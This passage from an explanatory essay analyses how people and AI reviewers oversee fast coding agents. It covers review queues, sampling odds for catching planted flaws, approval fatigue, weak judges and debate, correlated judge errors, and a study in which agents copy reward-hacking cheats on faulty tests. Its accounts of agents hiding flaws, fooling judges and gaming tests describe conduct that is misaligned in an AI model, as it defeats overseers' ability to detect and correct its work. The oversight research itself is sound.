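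But whoever sorts the changes has to recognize risk without reading them closely. The system Osmani describes uses clues such as file types and the size of a change to predict how much effort a review will take, not how much damage the change could do. Knight's loss began when someone forgot to copy a file to a server, a step that many sorting schemes would have rated as routine. Workers who know how the sorting works can also make a risky change look safe.

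Smaller changes are easier to understand and can also shorten the wait for review. Suppose workers split each of the 100 weekly changes into three parts, each taking a third as long to review. The senior can now review 360 parts a week and receives 300, so a part spends an average of a sixtieth of a week, or 40 minutes, waiting and being reviewed, down from two hours for a whole change. But every review includes some fixed work, such as figuring out what the change is for. If this adds 20% to the review time for each part, capacity falls to 300 a week, the same as the arrival rate, and the queue never stabilizes. Splitting can also hide a flaw that shows only when someone reads two parts together.

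Little is known about how well these remedies work for code. Several of the documents Treude and Baltes reviewed contain measurements, but none tested whether a proposed mechanism improves review. When Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, 73% said they were likely to adopt stricter automated tests, and 71% said they were likely to close obviously suspect submissions without review. These were the most popular options, and both take little effort. Using AI systems as first-pass reviewers appealed to 48%, though it raises problems of its own.

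### When speed alone is enough

A fast worker can't get past a check that holds every item until someone has examined it properly. The team handling a nuclear weapon has to wait for the reader, however quickly its members could do the next step. Where review works like this, extra speed only lengthens the queue, and flaws escape only if the organization gives in and starts skipping or skimming reviews. This may happen without anyone deciding on it. Osmani thinks it happened at the companies Faros studied, where reviewers couldn't keep up and merging unread code gradually became normal.

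Checks that come after the work has taken effect are more vulnerable. Speed alone can defeat them if the harm builds up faster than people can react and is hard to undo. If the shop's new code displays the wrong font, someone can restore the old version an hour later with little harm done, but Knight couldn't take back its trades.

Many controls against fraud are slow in this sense. The frauds in the fraud examiners' collection typically lasted months, long enough for colleagues to become suspicious and often for an annual audit or a compulsory holiday to occur. A worker who could do the same damage in an afternoon would finish before any of these happened. Even a mechanical check, such as a monthly bank reconciliation, may find the theft weeks after the money has gone.

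Sampling is less affected by speed. A random sample of 120 changes measures the quality of 30,000 changes almost as well as it measures that of 300. If an agent starts making the same mistake in a tenth of its work, the senior will probably find several examples within a week, and the shop can then hold back everything the agent has written until someone fixes the cause.

A rare flaw is much more likely to go unnoticed. If the senior reads a random 120 of 300 changes and catches 60% of the flaws in them, the chance of finding a single planted flaw is 24%. If there are 3,000 changes and the senior still reads 120, the chance is 2.4%. If a dishonest worker had to plant ten flaws, the senior would have a 94% chance of finding at least one among 300 changes, but only a 22% chance among 3,000. By producing ten times as much honest work, the worker can more easily hide the same ten flaws from an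 equally skilled checker who chooses what to read at random.

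## What happens to people who review capable machines

The senior programmer at the online shop became a good reviewer by writing refund code for years and getting some of it wrong. Now agents write the code and the senior only reads it. Even if the agents never improve and the queue stays short, the senior may be a worse checker in three years. Reading code gives less practice than writing it, and it's hard to stay alert when most of the code is fine.

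Psychologists noticed this problem in factories long before coding agents existed. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about the operators of industrial processes, such as those in chemical plants. Designers had automated whatever they could, which left operators to monitor the automatic system and take over if it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation made both jobs harder.

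Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level with a few adjustments, while a novice tends to overshoot in both directions. But these skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when the controls fail. The operator also needs to understand the plant's current state, which takes time. Bainbridge pointed out that the operators of the time had learned by running plants by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have done so.

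Monitoring is hard because attention fades. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's experiments, which found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens.

### An impossible task

Bainbridge also concluded that the human monitor has an impossible task, even with practice and alertness. Companies often automate a decision because a computer makes it faster and better than a person. A person asked to check the computer can't work through the same calculation in time, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, so it's unclear why anyone should believe the person when the two disagree.

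Suppose a machine gets 95 out of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, a person gets 80 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 23 decisions on average, and the machine will be right about 19 of those. If the person overrules the machine every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. If the person always defers to the machine, accuracy stays at 95%, the same as with no check.

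The person's opinion can still be useful, because the 23 disagreements include four of the machine's five mistakes. If the company can settle disagreements in some other way, such as a mechanical check or a slower investigation, it can catch most of the mistakes by looking into fewer than a quarter of the decisions. This works only if the person forms an opinion before seeing the machine's answer, because someone who sees the answer first may just agree with it.

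### Approving by habit

People also check less when a system has been reliable, which researchers call *complacency*. To some extent this is sensible. If one in a thousand of an agent's commands is dangerous, and it takes 30 seconds to check a command properly, a person has to work for more than eight hours to find one dangerous command. If the agent improves and only one in ten thousand is dangerous, it takes about two working weeks. Careful checking therefore becomes less rewarding as the agent improves, even though a single dangerous command may do as much damage as before.

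Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

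Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Approval fatigue*, the tendency to pay less attention as requests pile up, would explain this drop, but part of it might occur because testers who click without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner.

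The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also using the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and the testers were professionals. Most could probably have recognized the danger by reading the request carefully, so this looks mainly like a failure of attention.

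*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people respond when an agent tries to do more than it should. Participants who only answered requests as they came up approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw, while those who had written a policy for the agent beforehand approved 66.8%. Perhaps the second group assumed their policy had already dealt with anything serious. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that adding one safeguard can make people less careful about another.

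### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Recognizing a flaw in a program usually takes more knowledge than recognizing a dangerous command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well 36 programmers recognized flaws in code written by an agent. Each programmer had six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, one program was correct, one had a flaw that made the automatic tests fail, and one had a flaw that the tests missed.

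The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

One of the silent flaws was similar to the online shop's. A billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

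The programmers fixed 10 of 36 silent flaws in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in all 71 cases:

| What the programmer did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the flaw but didn't recognize it | 5 |
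| Recognized the flaw but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the flaw after checking for relevant problems | 26 |
| Fixed the flaw in some other way | 2 |

In 79% of cases where programmers left a flaw in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence hardly changed after they saw their first-round results. A company therefore couldn't find the reviews that missed flaws by asking reviewers how sure they were.

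Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent flaw and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough (on a five-point scale) on the task where they fixed the flaw.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the flaw and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of that difference is time spent fixing the flaw, so it doesn't show that the others would have caught it with five more minutes. Those who caught the flaw also spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, so a manager who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could favor the ones who miss flaws.

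### Skill or attention?

The study offers evidence that programming skill helps reviewers fix silent flaws. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, with two silent flaws each, so the comparison is between about 2 out of 12 and 8 out of 14. Participants also rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that programming skill was more useful than familiarity with the tools.

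The table also helps to separate skill from attention. In 14 of the 43 failures, the programmer checked for something specific to the task but looked for the wrong problem, misread the result or couldn't repair the code. Those failures look more like a lack of skill than a lack of attention. The other 29 are harder to classify, because an inattentive programmer might not bother to test a refund, but someone who doesn't know how billing code goes wrong might never think of it.

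The improvement between rounds, however, probably had more to do with attention than skill, since nobody becomes a much better programmer in one session. People went beyond the automatic tests in about 91% of cases in both rounds, but they were more likely to recognize the flaw in the second. One participant said that the first-round results had made them suspect a trap. Practice with this kind of task may also have helped.

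Any extra alertness may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came directly after a program that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Success also varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall rates are a poor guide to how often programmers miss flaws in general.

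A much larger dataset covers skill but not silent flaws. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to rate how well users understood their task in about 400,000 coding sessions. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%.

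This suggests that a working knowledge of the subject provides most of the benefit, so people may not need to match an agent's ability to direct it well. But a session could count as a verified success because its code passed the tests, and code with a silent flaw can also pass. So the results are better evidence about directing an agent than about checking its work.

### Showing people more

Agents might be easier to check if they showed their work more clearly. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this with an agent that searches the web, in three studies of 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology company.

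In the first study, the agent listed its steps in detail. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened six times, and only three of the users noticed.

The second study compared shorter displays. People caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But several people said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

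For the third study, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the evidence. People who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

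Confidence rose more than accuracy. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that green check marks contributed, since the interface showed one for any requirement listed as complete in the agent's own record. The study had too few participants to rule out a real gain in accuracy, and many people redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. On this evidence, better displays can save checkers time, but it's unclear whether they help them find more errors.

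### How experienced users supervise

People who use agents every day have developed their own ways of supervising them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent work and did much of their supervision beforehand, by restricting what the agent could do, agreeing on a plan with it, and dividing the work into small pieces.

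Some developers read every line of the agent's code, but many took shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they knew little about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit."

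Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything that a fast agent writes. But the silent flaws in the study of 36 programmers all passed the tests, so a developer who relied on test results would have missed them.

The interviews also showed that developers can lose knowledge of the code well before their general skill fades. Developers said they understood an agent's code only superficially because they hadn't written it. One struggled to make a change as small as adjusting a font size. That developer may have been as good a programmer as ever, but lacked the up-to-date picture that Bainbridge thought operators needed.

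Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

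This is a reasonable way to supervise, especially if people approve most requests out of habit anyway. Experienced users do seem to monitor differently, but the data don't show how many problems they missed, and nobody has yet measured whether they catch more. Some interruptions had little to do with mistakes, such as when the agent was slow or the user wanted to do the next step themselves. An agent that doesn't stop for approval also gives people more opportunity to interrupt it. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from other users to begin with.

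*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that the autonomy they gave agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. For security and compliance, 39% gave agents a high degree of autonomy, not far below the 53% who did so for testing. How closely someone watches an agent may therefore depend more on the person than on how much damage the agent could do.

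### Does oversight wear people down?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the broad claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." It argues that people who hand their work to agents practice less, lose track of what is happening, and begin to approve things without thinking. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is even easier to approve without scrutiny.

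The evidence for this is uneven. The experiments described above support the claim about attention, at least over a single session. The evidence on skill comes mostly from research on older automation and from self-reports, such as a user telling Dissanayake and colleagues that their own coding was "getting rusty." None of the agent studies above tested the same people's skills over months or years. Any loss of skill would come from no longer doing the work rather than from checking it, so a reviewer who kept writing some code by hand might avoid much of it.

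Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Experienced users' habits suggest that people are already adapting somewhat, but not that they are adapting enough.

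They propose six groups of remedies, which address different causes:

| Remedy | Example | What it mainly helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's | Independent judgement |
| Decision design | Agents ask for approval only when a person's judgement is needed | Time and attention |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Managers plant known errors in the agent's work | Finding out who has stopped looking |
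| Training | Reviewers regularly do the work without AI | Skill |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks | Attention |
| Role design | Reviewers don't benefit from approving the work | Motivation |

Mitchell and colleagues drew most of these ideas from earlier research and didn't test them on people overseeing agents. Some would use up much of the time that agents save. For example, a programmer who works without AI one day a week gives up a fifth of their review time. People also tend to dislike systems that make them think harder before accepting an answer.

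Planted errors are promising because real ones are rare. If one command in ten thousand is dangerous, a company could add one harmless imitation to every hundred commands. Reviewers would then have something to find, and the company could measure how often they find it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work towards the measure instead of its purpose. Someone also has to understand an error to plant it, so the company can't use planted errors to test how its reviewers handle flaws that nobody there would recognize.

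## Using AI systems as the checkers

An AI reviewer can read code about as fast as a coding agent writes it. If the online shop had one examine all 300 of the week's changes, coverage would return to 100%, and the last change would be checked as carefully as the first. How many flawed changes the shop caught would then depend on the reviewer's detection rate and on how easily the agents could learn to satisfy the reviewer.

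The shop would also have to choose which model does the checking. An older, weaker model may be easier to trust, since people have had longer to study it and it is probably worse at elaborate deception, but it will understand less of a newer agent's work. A model as capable as the agent can follow the work but may have the same blind spots.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave language models two such ratings in each of several games, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the model that tries to defeat oversight. If the overseen model's rating is higher than the overseer's by some gap, the overseer's chance of winning is:

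p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The overseer wins 76% of the time when it leads by 200 points, 50% when the gap is 0, 24% when it trails by 200, and 9% when it trails by 400.

These ratings measure skill at one game in one role. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They assume that general ability doesn't affect the game rating until a model is able enough to play at all, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above that level, they assume the game rating rises in a straight line with general ability until there is nothing left to learn. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one has greater general ability.

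Between the two plateaus, the slope of the line can differ between games and between the two roles in the same game. Suppose an overseer and an overseen model start with equal general ability and equal game ratings. Each then gains 200 points of general ability, which raises the overseer's game rating by 200 points but the overseen model's by 400. The overseer's chance of winning drops from 50% to 24%. So two models can be equal on a leaderboard but lack parity in the skills that a particular check requires.

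In the Debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model, the overseer, reads the transcript and decides who is right. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable overseers did better. More capable debaters were no harder to judge, presumably because each debater's extra skill worked against the other's. On another set of questions, ability made little difference in either role.

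Mafia is a party game with five villagers, who act as the overseers, and one secret member of the Mafia. The Mafia player eliminates someone each night, and each day the survivors discuss who the Mafia player might be and vote to eliminate a suspect. More capable models did better in both roles, but the villagers' ratings rose faster. In both games, general ability helped the overseer more than it helped the deceiver.

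### Overseeing in stages

A developer could try to bridge a large capability gap in stages, an approach called *nested oversight*. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, because a model that evaded its own overseer can't be trusted to oversee another model.

Suppose that an overseer leads by 400 game points when the two models have equal general ability, and that both game ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability. The developer wants to oversee a model that is 400 points more capable than the overseer. In a single step, the overseer's lead disappears, so it succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, it keeps a lead of 200 in each:

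| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best. With more steps, each one is safer, but there are more chances to fail. The benefit of adding a second step depends on the overseer's initial advantage. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

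Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their games to estimate how often nested oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ratings, with the best number of steps. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is much safer, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while an overseer playing at random would almost never win the other games.

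These figures are extrapolations, since nobody ran the chains. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but one bad overseer might make later failures more likely. The models in the games were instructed to deceive, and a model that had learned deception in training might be better or worse at it. Two debaters might also cooperate to mislead the judge. A real organization can combine several checks and investigate suspicious results, which most of these games don't allow. The ratings are more useful for learning what makes oversight easier than for predicting how often it will fail.

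### Weak judges of strong models

More recent experiments have tested weak judges on mathematics, programming and factual questions. In some of them, a developer trains a model on the judge's approval, as in RLHF but with an AI system in place of the human raters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it when a smaller model, the judge, accepted its solutions. The judge could solve about two thirds of such problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. As training continued, the judge accepted more and more solutions, but the share that were correct peaked and then fell.

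The researchers then added a critic, using the same model as the worker. The critic argued that each solution was wrong and received a higher reward when the judge agreed. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when they rewarded correct answers directly. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining, which is probably more important because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

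Critics could fool the judge too. In early runs, they wrote longer and longer objections and persuaded the judge to reject almost everything. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but also kept critics from explaining complicated objections properly.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles, with the weaker model of each pair as the judge. A critic made the judge more accurate in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

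When the judge in one of the unsuccessful pairs worked without a critic, it did its own checking for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so for only 16% to 31%. People can also become less careful when they have another safeguard to rely on. The study covered only five pairs, and the two conditions failed together, so it can't establish which matters more. But the results do suggest that a simpler design could work, since one critique helped as much as a full debate.

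Debate may help people more than it helps weak AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of a strong model. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead.

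The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models started out far more accurate than the human judges, so they had less room to improve. The human judges' 57.6% accuracy is still not much better than guessing between two answers. The study is therefore better evidence that debate can correct people's false beliefs than that it makes them reliable judges.

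It isn't clear whether a judge's weakness relative to the worker is the problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two very small models on school mathematics against various judges, nearly all at least as large as the worker. How thoroughly a worker ended up fooling its judge depended on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate this effect from that of the gap between judge and worker.

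One of Wang's judges was about 15 times the size of the worker. It accepted 16% of wrong answers before the worker's training and 47% near the end. So a checker that is much more capable than the worker can still be vulnerable if the worker trains against it for long enough. However, this judge had to answer yes or no immediately, and might have done better if it could have worked through each problem. Capability also isn't the whole explanation. Xu (2026) found in *The Oversight Gap* that AI monitors looking for leaked personal data closed 61% of their shortfall once someone told them what to compare.

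### When two checkers miss the same flaws

Suppose that the shop uses two reviewers, each about as capable as its coding agents, and that each misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. But some flaws are hard for both reviewers, and then:

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Let *m* be the share of flaws that each of two reviewers misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. Both reviewers then miss a share *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*) of the flaws. If *m* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.6, this is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 13.6%. The second reviewer reduces the escaped flaws by about a third, compared with four fifths if the misses were uncorrelated. If *r* is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

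AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

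Kim and colleagues also had some models grade other models' answers against their own. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. Training a strong worker on such a judge's approval could therefore teach the worker to repeat the judge's mistakes.

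Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers count only agreement beyond what chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would give the same answer about 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A similarity of 0 would mean that they agree no more often than models with unrelated errors, and 1 would mean that they always agree.

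Goel and colleagues tested nine AI judges and found that all of them gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for the models' real accuracy. One judge marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger model from another company as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, choosing a reviewer from a different company will provide less and less protection.

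Adding more judges doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the 0.6 in the shop's example is at the top of the range. For a panel of *k* judges with average correlation *r*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is roughly:

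effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At this correlation, adding more judges could never yield the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent ones, whereas Kohli's figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items, which would hardly ever happen if their errors were unrelated. However, the right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a separate study, found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

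Most of these measurements come from questions with fixed answers, and the two 2025 studies used models that are now old. The measurements don't directly cover how often two code reviewers miss the same flaw, but they make it unsafe to assume that the reviewers err independently and multiply their miss rates.

### When cheating spreads

Two agents can also share a fault because one has read the other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

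When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and shared a record of the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. Splitting a task between two agents, as in segregation of duties, gives little protection if the second agent imitates the first one's fraud.

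Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, but results varied a lot between models. One accepted cheat raised another OpenAI model's rate of cheating from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that in another team's study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

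One experiment added an AI reviewer that was the same model as the workers. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so sharing a model with the workers didn't stop it from recognizing their cheating. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw it cheated as well. The code showed them how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution could do. A reviewer can therefore catch more than 99% of cheats and still fail to stop a bad practice from spreading. Deleting rejected work from the record might help, but nobody has tested this.

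Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In teams with one cheater whose code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they got no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, so that a warning can reach the team first.

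The experiments gave agents an unusually strong temptation to cheat, because honest agents couldn't pass. In most of them, the researcher had also planted the first cheat. Even so, cheating didn't always spread. In networks of 256 agents, it reached 30% of agents on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. The results are a reason to test agents in groups as well as alone, but not a basis for predicting how often cheating would spread in an ordinary company.

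### More checking, and more to check

AI companies are using AI to automate their own research, which creates more work to oversee and better tools for overseeing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *oversight demand*, the amount of oversight the research needs, from *oversight capacity*, the ability to provide it. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight people actually provide. Capacity alone doesn't close this gap, since a company may have good reviewers but decide not to wait for them.

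Automation can narrow the gap in several ways. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to check it. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which would be impractical and unacceptable with human staff. More capable agents may also make fewer errors, which would reduce the need for checking.

But automation can widen the gap too. It adds to the volume of work, reduces people's hands-on knowledge, and may produce results that are harder to understand. If progress speeds up, each decision may have larger consequences, and the company may employ fewer researchers to do the checking.

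The online shop shows how both can happen at once. Suppose an AI reviewer can safely approve 60% of the shop's 300 weekly changes. That leaves 120, as many as the senior programmer can read. If the agents then double their output to 600 changes, the reviewer will leave 240, and half of those will go unread or get a hurried look. The AI reviewer has more than doubled the number of changes the shop can handle, but the shop is short of reviewers again.

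Nobody can predict which effect will be larger, so Chan and colleagues propose that companies measure both. Their suggestions include tracking how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems make high-stakes decisions, and how many defects turn up later in work that had passed review. A company would have reason to worry if high-stakes AI decisions and missed defects rose together. However, the defect count includes only defects that somebody eventually notices.

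### Testing AI checkers with planted errors

A company can avoid that weakness by planting errors, as it might to test human reviewers. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, did this with a system in which AI agents write tools for analyzing X-ray data. Each tool has to pass automatic checks and then a review by a model from a different company than the model that wrote it. Zhou planted 65 defects. The automatic checks let 47 through, and the AI reviewer caught all but one of those.

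The reviewer also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. A reviewer that rejected everything would catch every flaw, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. If the shop's AI reviewer performed like Zhou's, it would reject nearly all of the 15 flawed changes each week, but also about 165 of the 285 good ones. The senior has time for only 120 of those 180 rejections. The agents might handle some of them themselves by revising the code, but then the shop has to consider how repeated attempts affect the check.

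Zhou's system allows five submissions by default. The reviewer has no memory of earlier submissions because AI reviewers are more likely to approve vulnerable code when told that it passed before. This means the reviewer can't treat repeated submissions as a warning sign, but the system could count the rejections without showing them to the reviewer.

A small test can give a misleading impression of safety. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared versions of an AI review process on only eight cases, and concluded that the test was too small to show whether any version was better. The same applies to measuring a single reviewer. Even if it catches every planted flaw, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as this:

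| Planted flaws, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 47 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Zhou's reviewer missed one flaw out of 47, so the reviewer's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. A reviewer with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of missing at most one flaw.

The choice of errors matters as much as the number. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found five familiar kinds of bug every time. Other bugs were mistakes only under a particular business's conventions, such as an insurance program dividing every annual premium by 365 when the insurer counts the actual days in the year. Without a written specification, detection rates for these ranged from 0% to 100%. In five runs on a program that estimated interest rates by the wrong method, the AI reviewer flagged other issues each time and declared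 the program correct, so another run probably wouldn't have helped.

Planting such an error can take much less skill than finding it. An insurance clerk who can't follow the agent's code may still know how the company counts days, and could ask a programmer to change that one rule in a program known to be correct. People can therefore test an AI checker on work they couldn't review themselves, at least for the kinds of error they can think of. An agent that wanted to hide a flaw might choose one nobody had thought to plant, so the measured detection rate probably overstates how often the checker would catch deliberate sabotage. The rate would also be too high if the checker recognized the tests and checked them more carefully than real work.

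The shop can also use planted errors to test whether a second AI reviewer is worth having. It could give the same 200 flawed changes to both reviewers, without letting either see the other's verdict. If each reviewer misses 40, about 8 flaws should get past both when their misses are independent, and about 27 when the correlation between their misses is 0.6. If the actual count is closer to 27, the shop would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as a formal proof checker or a cap on refunds, than from a third AI reviewer.

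## Does the reassurance from human organizations depend on parity?

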